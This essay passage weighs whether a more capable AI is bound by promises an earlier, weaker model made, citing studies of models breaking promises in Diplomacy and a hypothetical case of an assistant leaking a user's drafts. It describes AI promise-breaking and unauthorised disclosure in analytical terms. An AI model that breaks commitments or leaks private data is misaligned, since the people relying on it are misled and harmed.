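They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they think the smarter version should count as a different person, whom the weaker one can't necessarily bind. Their analogy, which they say to treat with caution, is that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

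The analogy supports less than it seems to, because it bears more on whether the young AI was able to make a promise than on whether growing up cancels one. The main reason a four-year-old's promise doesn't bind the adult is that small children don't understand what they are promising. A promise made at twenty-five usually still binds at forty-five, however much the person has learned since.

The main reply to their argument is that a tendency to keep promises depends on training, which varies. Shi and colleagues found that models with similar rates of promise-breaking broke their promises in quite different ways. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tracked the promises models made to each other in the board game Diplomacy, also found differences in what they promised and which promises they broke. A company can measure these differences and train for the better behavior. Promise-keeping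 also seems a narrower goal for training than a full set of human values. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that such training is likely to fail once a system becomes far more capable, and tests on present models can't show that they are wrong.

Their argument concerns a system that nobody can check or punish, which fits Dana's situation more closely for the promise about her drafts than for the one about reviews. She sees every week whether a review has arrived, and the company has a reputation to protect, but she may never find out if model B sends the co-author a chapter. She shouldn't rely on any model's character, trained or inherited, to keep the drafts private. The company can store them where an assistant working for the co-author can't open them, so that a model can't send them even if it has no record of the promise or isn't disposed to keep it.
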